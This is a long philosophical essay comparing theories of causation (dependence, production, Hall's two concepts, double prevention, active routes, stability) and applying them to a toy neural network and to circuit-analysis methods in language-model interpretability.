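A more radical position is that dependence isn't a causal relation at all. In his draft paper *Productive Causation*, Abrams argues that to cause something is to produce it and that dependence belongs to the theory of explanation. His longer work *Production, not Dependence* makes the same case.

In one of his examples, Suzy turns off the office lights on her way out, not realising that Billy is still there. Charlie then comes in and stabs Billy, who would have seen him coming if the lights had been on. The wound depends on Suzy turning off the lights, but Charlie caused it. Charlie's role can be understood without Suzy's, but her action matters only because he stabbed Billy. Similarly, D could drive O in a network with no P, but P could not help activate O if D were off.

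Abrams answers Schaffer's point about the roles that causes play by noting that people also explain things by citing dependence in logic, mathematics and morality, where the dependence isn't causal. So dependence being useful in explanation doesn't show that it is causation. He thinks dependence is causal when it holds because one thing produced another. On this view, a plant's death depends on the missed watering only because a biochemical process killed the plant.

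Abrams goes further and claims that the facts about production determine all the facts about causal dependence. The small network is a problem for this claim. If the weight from S to O were 0 instead of −2, every activation with D, T and P on would be the same, and O would still receive 1 from D and 0 from S. But O would no longer depend on P, because S could not suppress O. The two networks differ only in a connection that carried nothing on this run. Abrams can include the wiring, or the laws that govern it, among the facts that determine dependence, but then production on the run doesn't determine dependence by itself. Mumford and Anjum have an easier answer. They can say that in the original network S has a power to suppress O that it didn't exercise.

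Henne, by contrast, argues in *One Concept of Causation with Paul Henne* that empirical work on causal judgment suggests there is only one concept of causation and that it is counterfactual.

### Processes that link the wrong things

Dowe's theory excludes triggers, but it also seems to include things that nobody would call causes. *Causation and Misconnections* (Dowe 2004) discusses two examples. In the first, a camera flash goes off just as a white billiard ball hits a black one and sinks it. The light exchanges a little energy with the black ball, so a physical process links the flash to the sinking. In the second, John turns on a heater, Jane opens a window, and the room ends up colder. Causal processes and interactions link the heater to the cold room, although the heater did nothing to make it colder.

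Dowe accepts that the flash is a partial cause of what the ball does if it changes the ball's momentum at all, and says people ignore it because its contribution is negligible. For the heater, he redescribes the effect. "Colder than before" covers many possible temperatures, and he thinks a real effect must be a definite physical state, such as the room's being at 4 °C. The heater is then a partial cause of that temperature, which sounds much less odd.

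Hausman had already criticised a similar move in Dowe's book. Dowe wanted to deny that hitting a tennis ball against a wall causes the wall to remain standing, and Hausman reads him as relying on the fact that "remaining standing" covers a range of physical states. But a plant's survival also covers a range of states, so the same reasoning would imply that watering a plant doesn't cause it to survive. Hausman recommended accepting a causal connection between the ball and the wall and explaining in some other way why nobody would call the ball a cause. Dowe's 2004 replies are close to this recommendation.

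But they create a problem for the verdict on P. In a real electrical device, a little heat or stray current would probably pass from P to O through the circuit board. If every contribution counts, however small, P is a partial cause of O. A stricter rule in Dowe's book might exclude the heat, because it requires an interaction that connects the particular quantities. For example, giving a rolling steel ball an electric charge doesn't cause it to hit another ball, since no interaction links its charge to its momentum. But a stray current carries the same quantity as the signal, so the theory would count P as a cause of O because of the leak. It would still treat the route through S, which explains why O is on, as mere quasi-causation.

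Hausman also objects that a process linking D to O links O to D as well, so conserved quantities alone don't determine which is the cause. Dowe adds a separate account of causal direction, based on patterns of correlation among events. Hausman replies that this account gives at best a sign of the direction and doesn't explain why people can use causes to control effects but not the reverse.

### Is the theory new?

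In *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, Froeyman argues that neither Salmon nor Dowe offered a new account of what causation is. In Salmon's 1984 theory, a process is causal only because it can take part in causal interactions. Salmon defined an interaction by comparing what two processes do after they meet with what they would have done if they had not met, so Froeyman concludes that the theory's basic causal relation is counterfactual dependence. This supports Kitcher's diagnosis, but Salmon had already abandoned that version of the theory.

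Dowe wanted causal processes to capture causation within a single object, as when a spaceship's inertia keeps it moving. Froeyman replies that in this case inertia is just another name for the motion, so it can't be the motion's cause. He also argues that world-lines are unnecessary, because objects possess the conserved quantities and it is simpler to say that objects exchange them. The resulting theory is very close to one that David Fair proposed in 1979, on which causation is the transfer of energy or momentum between physical objects.

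The second step needs more support. Salmon required transmission because Fair's theory could not distinguish energy that travels along a path from energy that only appears at each point on it, as it does under the moving spot. Even if Froeyman is right, the verdict on P is the same, because on Fair's theory too, no energy or momentum passes from P to O through S.

Froeyman's comparison of Dowe with Fair matters more for the dispute about the gun. He reads Fair as proposing to redefine "cause" in physical terms, and he thinks Dowe's theory does the same. If so, Dowe can't dismiss ordinary judgments about triggers by claiming to have discovered what causation is. He has to show that the new definition is worth adopting, which is difficult because he also holds that the distinction between causes and quasi-causes makes no practical difference.

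Mumford and Anjum's account avoids these problems that conserved quantities raise, and so does Abrams's claim that causation is production. Both accounts can also apply to subjects such as economics and psychology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes have nothing resembling a conservation law. But they are less definite than Dowe's account. Mumford and Anjum don't try to define causation in more basic terms, and Abrams leaves open which theory of production is correct, so neither account provides a test for whether one number in a computation produces another.

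## Hall's view that there are two kinds of causation

Hall does provide such a test, as part of an argument that dependence theorists and production theorists are describing different relations. He lists five principles about causation and holds that all of them are true:

- Dependence: if an event counterfactually depends on another, wholly distinct event, then that other event is a cause of it.
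- Omissions: the failure of an event to occur can be a cause, and it can be an effect.
- Transitivity: whatever causes one of an event's causes is itself a cause of that event.
- Locality: a sequence of causal intermediates, continuous in space and time, connects each cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: what a process is like in itself, together with the laws of nature, determines its causal structure. Its surroundings make no difference.

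Hall argues that no single relation satisfies all five theses, because Dependence and Omissions each conflict with each of the other three. He concludes that events can stand in two causal relations. The one he calls dependence satisfies Dependence and Omissions, and the one he calls production satisfies Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness.

### Preemption

A dependence theorist could avoid the conflict by giving up Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness. Hall thinks this would leave dependence theories unable to deal with preemption, in which one cause brings about an effect that something else would otherwise have brought about. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, is plainly a cause of the shattering. But the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown, or if her rock had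 vanished at any point in its flight.

Lewis's chain of dependence dealt with the backup in the small network because O depended on the relay R. But the shattering doesn't depend on any event between it and Suzy's throw. Lewis's later theory of influence does better, because a slightly different throw would have broken the bottle in a slightly different way. Hall replies with a case he credits to Steve Yablo. Billy throws a "Smart Rock", which has sensors, a computer, its own propulsion, and instructions to make the bottle shatter exactly how and when it actually does. Suzy's throw is just right, so the Smart Rock never intervenes. Her throw still causes the shattering, although no change to it would have changed how or when the bottle shattered.

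In the ordinary case, Suzy's throw still differs from Billy's in two ways. First, a continuous series of causes leads from her hand to the shattering. Second, her throw, the flight of her rock and the shattering are just like the events that would have occurred if Billy had stayed at home, and then the shattering would have depended on her throw. A theory that uses the first difference to identify the cause relies on Locality, and one that uses the second relies on Intrinsicness. Lewis's account, which uses chains, already relied on Transitivity.

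Preemption is easy to build into a network. Suppose the small network has a second driver, B, which switches on only when D is off:

B = max(0, 1 − D)

O = max(0, D + B − 2S)

When D is 1 and S is silent, B is 0 and O takes its value from D. If D were 0, B would be 1 and O would still be 1. D produces O's activity, but O doesn't depend on D.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classes backup heads in language models as a similar case of preemption. These are attention heads that take over when researchers ablate another head. Mueller says simple ablation would find the original head and miss the backup. This is true only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss. If it makes up for all of it, as B does, ablating the original head changes nothing, and the researcher misses both. He also warns about components that are active together and each sufficient for the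 effect, like two rocks that hit the bottle at the same moment. He knew of no confirmed example in a large language model, where the effects of several components usually add up, so each makes some measurable difference.

### The bomber and its escort

In Hall's main example of double prevention, Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target, and Billy is flying the only fighter escorting her. Billy sees an enemy fighter and shoots it down. Suzy never notices, and she bombs the target as planned. If Billy hadn't fired, the enemy would have shot her down and prevented the bombing. In the small network, Suzy's flight corresponds to D, Billy's shot to P, the enemy's attack to S and the bombing to O.

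The bombing depends on Billy's shot, so by Dependence the shot is one of its causes. Locality implies that it isn't, because no continuous series of events leads from the shot to the bombing. Some people reply that the series exists but includes omissions, namely the enemy's failures to approach, aim and fire. Hall answers that these omissions, if they have locations at all, are located where the attack would have taken place. That need not be near Suzy's actual route, since she might have swerved to avoid the attack. He adds that double prevention can occur even among colliding balls, when one collision prevents a second that would have prevented a third. If such cases counted as action at a distance, almost every possible set of physical laws would allow it.

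The conflict with Intrinsicness arises because the enemy pilot was waiting for orders from his base when Billy fired. The base would have ordered him to attack Suzy in one version of the story and to return home in another. Billy's shot, Suzy's flight and the bombing are exactly the same in both versions, but the bombing depends on the shot only in the first. Anyone who accepts both Dependence and Intrinsicness has to count the enemy commanders' intentions among the causes of the bombing, which Hall calls ridiculous.

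The small network has this feature too. With D and P at 1, S is 0 and O is 1 whether T is on or off, but O depends on P only when T is on. To keep Intrinsicness, a dependence theorist would have to count T as a cause of O's activity, although T can only work against it.

On Hall's view, therefore, P causes O in the small network in the sense of dependence but not production. D causes O in both senses, but when the second driver B is present, D causes O only in the sense of production. The trigger pull in Schaffer's example causes the shot in the sense of dependence, so Hall can agree with the gunsmith without claiming that anything passes from the trigger to the bullet.

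He also argues that the two relations serve different purposes. Someone who asks what led up to the bombing wants to hear about Suzy's flight, while someone who asks why it happened, given that an enemy fighter was nearby, wants to hear about Billy. For decisions, Hall thinks that only dependence matters. If a team will certainly win without a player and will probably lose with them, a player who only wants the team to win should sit out, even though they could help produce a win only by playing. A researcher who wants to change a model's output likewise needs to know what the output depends on.

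### A test for production

Hall defines dependence simply as counterfactual dependence. His definition of production, which he calls speculative, is more complicated and begins with sufficiency. A set of events at one time is sufficient for a later event if the later event follows from the laws of nature and the premises that every event in the set occurs and that no other events occur at that time. The premise that no other events occur is usually false, but it serves to isolate what the events in the set can bring about by themselves. A set is minimally sufficient if it is sufficient and no smaller part of it is.

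The basic idea is that if an event has exactly one minimally sufficient set at some earlier time, the members of that set are its producers at that time. Hall applies this at every moment between cause and effect, so in the small network something has to carry D's value forward while S computes its own. Let a unit M do this, as the residual stream would in a transformer:

M = D

O = max(0, M − 2S)

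In the version with the trigger, if D alone is active at the start, T is off, so S stays silent and O becomes active. No set without D has this effect, so D is the only producer and P is not one.

The default-on version is harder because its suppressor is active without a trigger. The table shows what happens when only certain units start active.

| Active at the start | M | S | O |
|---|---|---|---|
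| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D and P | 1 | 0 | 1 |

D alone is not sufficient for O, because S switches on and blocks it. The only minimally sufficient set is {D, P}, so the basic idea wrongly implies that P is a producer.

Hall noticed this problem in one of his own diagrams and added two constraints. To apply them, one takes two sets of events that are each minimally sufficient for a given event, one set at an earlier time and one at a later time, and traces the members of the later set back to the earlier time.

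1. The search must find nothing outside the earlier set. Otherwise production would not be transitive.
2. The search must find everything in the earlier set. Otherwise some event would help to produce the effect without acting through anything in between.

An event has what Hall calls a pure causal history if it has exactly one minimally sufficient set at each moment and these sets satisfy both constraints. In the default-on network, the minimally sufficient set at the middle moment is {M}, since M is enough to activate O when nothing else is active. Tracing back from M to the start leads only to D. P is also in the earlier set but is not reached this way, which violates the second constraint. O therefore has no pure causal history going back to the start, and the test does not yet give a result.

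Hall then looks for a simpler case to use as a blueprint. If we remove the suppressor from the default-on network, D alone is sufficient for O, M alone is sufficient at the middle moment, and M traces back to D. Both constraints hold, so D produces O in this reduced network. In the full network, D, M and O have the same activations and the same connections to one another, so by Intrinsicness D produces O there too. No blueprint shows that P produces O. Such a blueprint would need a pure causal history running from P through a unit active at the middle moment, and the only such unit is M, which P does nothing to activate. Production in general is then any chain of steps that each pass the test, which makes it transitive.

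In this calculation, "no other events" means that every other unit is at 0 while the weights and biases stay the same. If the bias that keeps S active counted as an event, it would be absent too, and D would be sufficient from the start. The verdict is the same on either reading. The blueprint also requires that removing a unit changes the circumstances and not the laws, which fits Hall's practice of treating the connections between neurons as events.

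Preemption works in a similar way. Suzy's throw and Billy's throw each form a minimally sufficient set for the shattering, so the basic test gives no result. Removing Billy gives a blueprint that matches Suzy's actual throw, her rock's flight and the shattering. Removing Suzy gives a blueprint in which Billy's rock hits the bottle, which matches nothing that actually happened. But the match for Suzy isn't perfect, because the gravity of Billy's rock shifts hers very slightly, and Hall doesn't say here how close a match has to be. The match is exact in the small network, but removing one component of a language model usually changes many activations a little, so a researcher using the test there would need to know how close is close enough.

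The default-on network also challenges one of Hall's secondary claims, that nothing can produce an omission. His argument assumes that a world in which nothing happens stays that way, but in this network S becomes active when every other unit is at 0. P's activity is then minimally sufficient for S's silence, so P may count as producing it. P still doesn't produce O, because Hall allows only genuine events into his sets, which means S's silence cannot produce anything.

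### The short circuit

Dependence and Transitivity conflict when one event both creates a threat and removes it. In Hall's example, Billy sees that Suzy is about to throw a rock at a window and runs to stop her. He trips over a root, and she breaks the window. If he hadn't tripped, he would have stopped her, so the breaking depends on the trip. If he hadn't run, he wouldn't have tripped. Dependence and Transitivity together imply that Billy helped cause the breaking by running to prevent it.

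To build such a case in the small network, let a single input x set both the trigger and the double preventer, and keep D at 1:

T = x

P = x

| Setting | x | T | P | S | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x on, P overwritten with 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x off, T held at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

P depends on x, and when x is on, O depends on P, because overwriting P with 0 turns O off. On Hall's view, x is still not a cause of O in either sense. O doesn't depend on x, because O is on whether x is on or off. Dependence isn't transitive, so O can depend on P, and P on x, without O depending on x. Production is transitive, but P doesn't produce O, so there is no chain of production from x to O.

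This matters for anyone who tests a circuit one connection at a time. Suppose a researcher starts from the run with x on. Turning x off changes P, overwriting P with 0 while T stays at 1 changes S, and overwriting S with 1 changes O. All three results are correct, and a diagram based on them shows a path from x through P and S to O. The input x does not affect the output, but a reader of the diagram would naturally conclude that it does.

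Mueller argues that counterfactual dependence is generally not transitive in neural networks, so researchers should expect cases where A affects B and B affects C, but A makes no difference to C. He recommends reading each connection in a circuit diagram as a claim only about the two components it joins. He draws on Halpern's conditions that guarantee transitivity. One version requires that A can give B every value that B can take, and that every path from A to C goes through B. Mueller thinks that networks will rarely satisfy such conditions, because many neurons influence each unit and the number of paths between two neurons grows exponentially with the number of layers between them.

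Neither P nor S satisfies both requirements. In the short circuit, x can give P both of its values, but there is a second path from x to O through T. Every path from x to O goes through S, but x can never switch S on.

Mueller's main exception is a causal bottleneck, a component through which all the information from A to C must pass. He suggests that the whole residual stream at the end of a layer could serve as one, though it is too coarse to interpret easily. But a bottleneck is not enough by itself. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, discusses an example from Michael McDermott in which a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he pushes the detonator with his left. There is only one path from the bite to the explosion, yet the bomb would have exploded without the bite. The bite changes which hand he uses, but the explosion depends only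 on whether he pushes the detonator.

Thresholds can produce the same pattern in a network. Suppose a unit U sets P to 2 when U is on and to 1 when U is off, with D and T at 1. P depends on U, and O depends on P, since O would be off if P were 0. But P silences S at either 1 or 2, so U makes no difference to O. P is a bottleneck between U and O, but U cannot set it to 0. Mueller's suggestion about the residual stream therefore also needs Halpern's other requirement, that the earlier component be able to give the residual stream every value it can take.

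An obvious remedy is to include only components that change the final output when ablated, but Mueller shows that this can miss intermediate steps. Earlier researchers had found a circuit in Pythia 70M, a small language model, that continues numbered lists, predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The circuit included a feature for the next item in a sequence but didn't show how the model computed that feature, because the method had kept only what affected the final prediction. Mueller ran the method again with the feature's own activation as the target. He found features for particular numbers in the earliest layer, features for lists of numbers in the next, and features for increasing sequences after that. He also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts he used more than the way the model counts. Including every local connection makes the circuit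 too large to understand, so Mueller recommends keeping some of them and using more varied inputs to filter out the incidental ones.

### Active routes

Hitchcock's own remedy is to examine one route at a time. To test a route from a cause to an effect, we hold every intermediate variable off the route at its actual value and change the cause. If the effect changes, the route is active. For Hitchcock, one event causes another if an active route connects them in an appropriate model.

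This handles preemption without Transitivity. If a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee doesn't, the death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot. But it does depend on that shot if we hold fixed that the supervisor didn't shoot. In the network with the second driver, if we hold B at 0 and turn D off, O turns off. Likewise, given that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would have stayed whole if Suzy hadn't thrown hers.

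The active-route account also seems to handle short circuits correctly. In an example that Hitchcock takes from an early draft of Hall's paper, a boulder falls and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Hitchcock's model contains only the fall, the duck and the survival. One route from the fall to the survival runs through the duck, and the other is direct, with no variable in between to hold fixed. The hiker would also survive without the boulder, so neither route is active and the fall doesn't count as a cause of his survival.

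In the small network, however, the result depends on whether the trigger T is a separate unit. If x acted on S directly, the wiring would be like Hitchcock's model and no route from x to O would be active. But when T is a separate unit, we can hold it at 1 and turn x off. P is then 0, S is 1 and O is 0, as in the last row of the table above. The route through P is active, so x is a cause of O. Halpern's 2015 definition gives the same answer, because it also lets us hold T at its actual value.

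Hitchcock discusses this problem himself. He adds a variable for the boulder's presence one metre from the hiker's head, when it is too late to duck. If the boulder had been there without having fallen, the hiker would not have seen it coming and would have died. Adding the variable therefore makes the route through the duck active. Hitchcock replies that a boulder appearing in mid-air is too far-fetched to take seriously, so the model with the extra variable isn't appropriate.

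This reply is harder to apply to a network. No input to the short circuit makes T active while x is off, so in that sense the combination is as unnatural as the boulder in mid-air. But researchers routinely create such combinations by overwriting activations. Whether x counts as a cause depends on whether researchers consider only combinations that some input could produce.

Hitchcock mentions a more useful distinction here, between the effect of one variable on another along a particular route and its net effect along all routes. In the short circuit, x has an effect on O through P, but its effect through T cancels this exactly, leaving no net effect. A circuit diagram that shows both routes and records that they cancel is accurate. To discover the cancellation, the researcher has to test the effect of x on O as well as each link.

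Broadbent (2010), in *Causes of causes*, raises a different objection to active routes. Even if the method classifies every case correctly, it doesn't explain why a cause of an event's cause is usually also a cause of the event. For example, a throw causes a rock to hit a bottle, the impact causes the bottle to break, and the throw seems to cause the breaking because of these two causal links. If causation isn't transitive, something else has to account for this.

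Broadbent proposes a further necessary condition on causation: if c causes e, then c would not have occurred if e had not occurred. He argues that this condition holds in the cases where causation behaves as if it were transitive. The boulder case does not meet it, since there is no reason to think that the boulder would not have fallen if the hiker had died. The condition excludes x in the short circuit for the same reason.

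The condition relies on the kind of backward reasoning that Lewis ruled out, and Broadbent says that he has no replacement for Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. It is also unclear whether P, or even D, meets the condition. If O had been off in the small network, that might have been because D was off or because P was. A researcher can't settle the question by overwriting O with 0, because that changes nothing earlier in the network. Broadbent has identified something that active routes don't explain, but his condition is not much help with circuits.

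### Two concepts or two kinds?

Hall's title refers to two concepts of causation, but he is willing to say instead that there are two kinds. He borrows a comparison from Tim Maudlin. A woman can be a child's mother by supplying the egg, by carrying the pregnancy or by bringing the child up. Hall doesn't know whether these are three concepts of a mother or three ways of being one. He thinks the same question about causation makes no difference to his view, as long as everyone agrees that dependence and production need different analyses.

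Whether there are two concepts of causation or two kinds matters to the dispute about P. If there are two concepts, "P causes O" is ambiguous, so a dependence theorist who asserts it and a process theorist who denies it may both be right. If there are two kinds, P is a cause of O without qualification, just as a woman who is a mother in only one of the three ways is still a mother. The process theorist is then wrong to deny that P causes O, although right that P doesn't produce O.

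De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Confusion and Bad Arguments in the Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, summarise Hall's view as the claim that C causes E if and only if E depends on C or C produces E, which favours the second reading. They classify it as a view about the concepts people use in everyday causal judgments, not about how many causal relations there are in the world. They find his method sound for that purpose because he holds his own theory to the same intuitions that he uses against others. They accuse Dowe of failing to do this when he dismisses ordinary judgments about prevention. They don't claim that Hall's conclusion is correct.

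Hall offers little evidence about everyday judgments. He says informal polling suggests people disagree about whether Billy's shot caused the bombing, but he presents no experiments. His view would explain the disagreement, since people could be thinking of different relations. But people might also disagree because a single concept of causation has unclear boundaries.

Hall also admits that he has no positive argument for dividing the five principles where he does. He reasons that one concept won't satisfy all five, that two will, and that nobody has found a conflict within either group, so he adopts the division as a working hypothesis. He has a "strong hunch" that causation by omission can only be counterfactual dependence, which would explain why Omissions belongs with Dependence. But somebody who agrees with Beebee about absences can accept Dependence and reject Omissions.

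Hitchcock's work also weakens Hall's case. Hall argued that dependence theories need Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness to deal with preemption. But Hitchcock's active routes handle the standard cases using only counterfactuals about what happens when we hold other things fixed, so preemption doesn't force anyone to accept production as a separate relation. The difference between D and P is a better argument for production. Both have active routes to O and get the same score in an ablation experiment, but O receives its activation from D and nothing from P. A theory that mentions only dependence can describe this difference in terms of the wiring, but it gives no reason to treat it as a difference between two causal relations.

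### A double preventer with a backup

Some cases combine double prevention with preemption. Suppose a second fighter is escorting Suzy and would have shot the enemy down if Billy hadn't. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and his shot still doesn't produce it. So on Hall's view, Billy's shot doesn't cause the bombing in either sense. But if Billy deserved some credit when he was the only escort, it seems odd that he should lose all of it because another pilot was ready to shoot but didn't.

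The network with the backup Q has this structure. O neither depends on P nor is produced by it, yet P is a cause of O under both Lewis's chain of dependence and Halpern's definition.

Hall accepts that this is a problem. In the master's thesis *Unified and Dis-unified Analyses of Causation*, Taylor (2005) treats such cases as a serious objection to any theory that assigns different examples to different notions of causation. Taylor prefers a modified version of a theory by Schaffer that combines dependence and processes in a single definition.

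Hall's tentative answer, which he says Yablo inspired, is to relax the idea of dependence. If we hold fixed the fact that the second escort did not fire, the bombing depends on Billy's shot after all. This also explains why we have little inclination to give Billy credit when an invulnerable shield protects Suzy's bomber and there is no second escort. It is hard to say what we could hold fixed in that case to make his shot matter. In the network, a weight of 0 from S to O would act as the shield, and nothing we held fixed would then make O depend on P.

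But this answer is the same as the method of active routes, and it has two awkward consequences for Hall. First, Suzy's throw at the bottle now counts as a cause in the relaxed sense of dependence, because we can hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit, so her throw no longer shows that production can occur without any kind of dependence. Second, in the short circuit, O depends on x if we hold T at 1. The relaxed notion counts P as a cause when it has a backup, but it also counts x as a cause, which Hall wanted to avoid. He could allow us to hold fixed only things that stayed inactive, such as Q or the second escort. That would include P and exclude x, but he would need a reason for the restriction other than that it gives the answers he wants.

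### The choice of units

Hall's last complication is especially relevant to networks. It concerns a box that has two inputs and fires if and only if both are active. When it fires, both inputs seem to have helped produce the firing. Inside the box, however, one input works by double prevention, silencing a neuron that would have blocked the signal from the other. Hall thinks that both descriptions are legitimate, so that input is a producer if we treat the box as a single unit but not if we describe the neurons inside. Causal judgments are relative to a level of description, and context determines which level we use.

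The default-on network is a box of this kind. With inputs of 0 and 1, O is active exactly when D and P both are. A researcher who treats everything between the inputs and the output as one component will find that D and P jointly produce O's activity, while one who treats S as a separate component will find that only D produces it.

So the claim that P is not a producer holds only relative to a choice of components, and interpretability researchers use several kinds, including neurons, attention heads and learned features. The claim that O depends on P is less sensitive to that choice, since grouping units together doesn't change what happens to the output when P is set to 0.

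## Views on which only some double prevention is causation

Hall counts both the trigger pull and the escort pilot's shot as causes only in the dependence sense. But nearly everyone says that pulling a trigger causes a gun to fire, while many people hesitate to say that the pilot caused the bombing. Other philosophers have looked for a difference between the two cases that would explain this.

### Interrupting and blocking

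Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, distinguishes cases by whether the obstacle was already at work. In a cocked gun, the sear holds back the spring until someone pulls the trigger. Skow calls this interrupting double prevention and says it is causation. In blocking double prevention, which Skow says is not causation, the double preventer stops the obstacle before it starts holding anything back.

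Skow's main example of blocking comes from Hall. An enemy pilot called Newt is on a routine patrol when radar spots a bomber. Newt's base is about to order him to attack it, but a malfunction blows up his plane. The bomber destroys its target, which it wouldn't have done if Newt's plane had kept working. Few people would say that the malfunction caused the destruction of the target, and Skow's explanation is that Newt never held the bomber back.

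Two more cases fit the pattern. If two pillars lean against each other and somebody shoves one away, the other falls, and the shove caused the fall. The first pillar was already holding up the second, so the shove interrupted that support. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April keeps lightning in May from burning a forest, so the forest is still there for lightning to burn in June. The rain did not cause the June fire, because the May lightning had not yet happened when the rain fell.

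On Skow's view, a double preventer can interrupt something and still count only as blocking. In a real case he discusses, a group of brothers rode to another town to kill a man named Ross. Somebody sent Ross a warning by telegram, and a judge named Tally telegraphed the operator not to deliver it. The brothers killed Ross. Tally's message interrupted the warning, but nothing had yet held up the killers, so Skow classifies the case as blocking. On his view, then, Tally's telegram did not cause Ross's death. This is harder to accept than the verdict about Newt's malfunction, perhaps because Tally wanted Ross to die.

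Skow also argues that the standard objections to counting double prevention as causation apply only to blocking. One is that causes could then act at a distance. Newt's plane can explode far from the bomber because Newt was only a potential obstacle. An obstacle actually holding something back has to be in contact with it, as the sear is with the spring, and whatever removes the obstacle has to reach it there. Skow admits that this is not a proof.

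Another objection is that double prevention conflicts with transitivity in short circuits, such as Billy's trip over the root. Skow replies that the threat in a short circuit never succeeds, so the double preventer only blocks it. He then tries to construct a version in which the double preventer interrupts the threat. Billy runs to save a bottle from a falling branch and kicks a basketball on the way. He catches the branch, but the ball bounces off a tree and hits him, and he drops the branch on the bottle. Skow says Billy's running is a cause of the breaking here, so the case doesn't violate transitivity.

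A time lock makes this reply less convincing. Suppose somebody sets a lock that keeps a waiting customer out for an hour and then opens, and the customer walks in. The opening interrupts the lock's hold, so on Skow's view it causes the customer to enter. Setting the lock caused the opening, so by transitivity it also caused the customer to enter, although it only delayed him. Skow could correctly answer that it caused him to enter at ten rather than at nine, but a defender of the short-circuit objection may still think that delaying something does not cause it.

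The third objection is that double prevention works through an omission, and omissions can't be causes or effects. Skow answers that when the trigger moves, the sear stops pushing on the spring, and that stopping is an event because it is a change, unlike merely failing to push. This answers the objection about omissions but doesn't meet Dowe's requirement of a physical process.

The distinction also commits Skow to saying that disconnecting a dying patient's life support causes the death, because it interrupts what is already keeping the patient alive. This is awkward because many people think disconnecting life support is easier to justify than giving a lethal injection, on the grounds that it allows the death and does not cause it. Skow suggests that disconnecting life support can still be morally equivalent to allowing a death if it only returns the patient to a state in which it would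 have been permissible to leave them.

### Stable and unstable dependence

*Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward 2006) explains the same reactions by how easily a change in circumstances would break the dependence. Woodward's thesis is mainly about which cases people readily judge to be causation, whereas Skow's is about which cases are.

Woodward starts from an example of Lewis's, in which Lewis writes a strong letter of recommendation that gets somebody a job. Other candidates take other jobs, and as a result people meet, marry and have children who would not otherwise have existed. The children's eventual deaths depend on the letter, but it sounds absurd to say that the letter caused them. Shooting somebody at point-blank range is different, because a person shot that way would die in almost any ordinary circumstances.

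Dependence involves two conditionals, and Woodward asks about the stability of each:

1. If the cause occurred, the effect would occur.
2. If the cause did not occur, the effect would not occur.

He thinks the stability of conditional 1 matters more to people's judgments. In the letter case, conditional 2 is stable, since those children would almost never have existed without the letter, but conditional 1 is fragile, because many small changes would have led to different marriages even with the letter.

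The escort pilot's shot does badly on both. Even with the shot, Suzy might have changed her mind about the bombing, or a second enemy might have appeared. Without the shot, the enemy pilot might have decided not to attack. Woodward thinks people give particular weight to changes in human decisions. Halpern and Pearl suggest that people would be more willing to call the shot a cause if preprogrammed drones replaced Suzy and the enemy, and Woodward thinks they are probably right.

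Woodward's example of stable double prevention comes from the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes certain enzymes to digest lactose. When there is no lactose, a repressor protein keeps the bacterium from reading the genes for these enzymes. Lactose inactivates the repressor, so the bacterium makes the enzymes. No continuous process leads from the lactose to the enzymes, yet genetics textbooks say that lactose controls their production. Woodward points out that the arrangement works across the conditions a bacterium is likely to meet, and that natural selection favoured its parts together, since a repressor that lactose could not inactivate would be useless.

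On this view, Hall's two concepts are a single concept with two dimensions, dependence and stability. What Hall calls production is very stable dependence.

Skow offers a counterexample. Suzy shoves one of the leaning pillars and the other falls. If Suzy had not shoved it and the room's temperature had been slightly different, a second person would have. Without Suzy, the other pillar would have stayed up, but only because the temperature was exactly what it was. The dependence is unstable, yet her shove obviously caused the fall.

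This doesn't refute what Woodward wrote. The second person makes only conditional 2 unstable. Conditional 1 is still stable, since the pillar falls at any temperature if Suzy shoves it. Woodward says that a causal claim with this profile will seem unproblematic. He also limits his claims about stability to simple cases without backups. A better counterexample would make conditional 1 unstable, perhaps with a clamp that would have caught the falling pillar if the room had been slightly warmer. People would probably still say that the shove caused the fall. Woodward could reply, as he already says, that stability is only one influence on such judgments, but this makes his claim harder to test.

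The lactose case does not favor either account, because the repressor is already acting on the genes when the lactose arrives, so Skow counts the lactose as interrupting it. But suppose a bacterium has lactose from the start, and the lactose inactivates each new repressor molecule before it reaches the genes. The dependence is just as stable as before, but now the lactose blocks the repressor instead of interrupting it. Skow has to say that lactose causes enzyme production in one bacterium and not in the other, a distinction that would be of little use to a geneticist, since the same molecules interact in the same way in both.

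### Applying the two accounts to the small network

Neither Skow nor Woodward uses the small network as an example, so the verdicts below come from applying their accounts to it. For Woodward's account, we can restrict every input to 0 or 1 and count the settings of the other inputs in which each conditional holds.

| Version and cause | Cause on, O on | Cause off, O off | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
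| Trigger version, D | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Trigger version, P | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Default-on version, D | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Default-on version, P | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

In the trigger version, dependence on D is much more stable than dependence on P, which holds only when both the driver and a threat are present. This matches the intuition that D is the more obvious cause. In the default-on version, where the threat is always present, dependence on P is exactly as stable as dependence on D, so Woodward's account gives no reason to treat them differently.

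Unlike Woodward, the count gives every setting equal weight. If D is on for nearly every input a model receives, dependence on P in the default-on version is very stable. He accepts that people may disagree about which changes matter, but once they have chosen a set, whether the dependence holds under those changes is an objective question.

On Skow's account, by contrast, P does not cause O in the default-on version, because P blocks S rather than interrupting it. Each unit takes only one value in a single pass through the network, so when P is 1, S is 0 and never subtracts anything from O. The positive bias means that S would have been active without P, not that S was active first.

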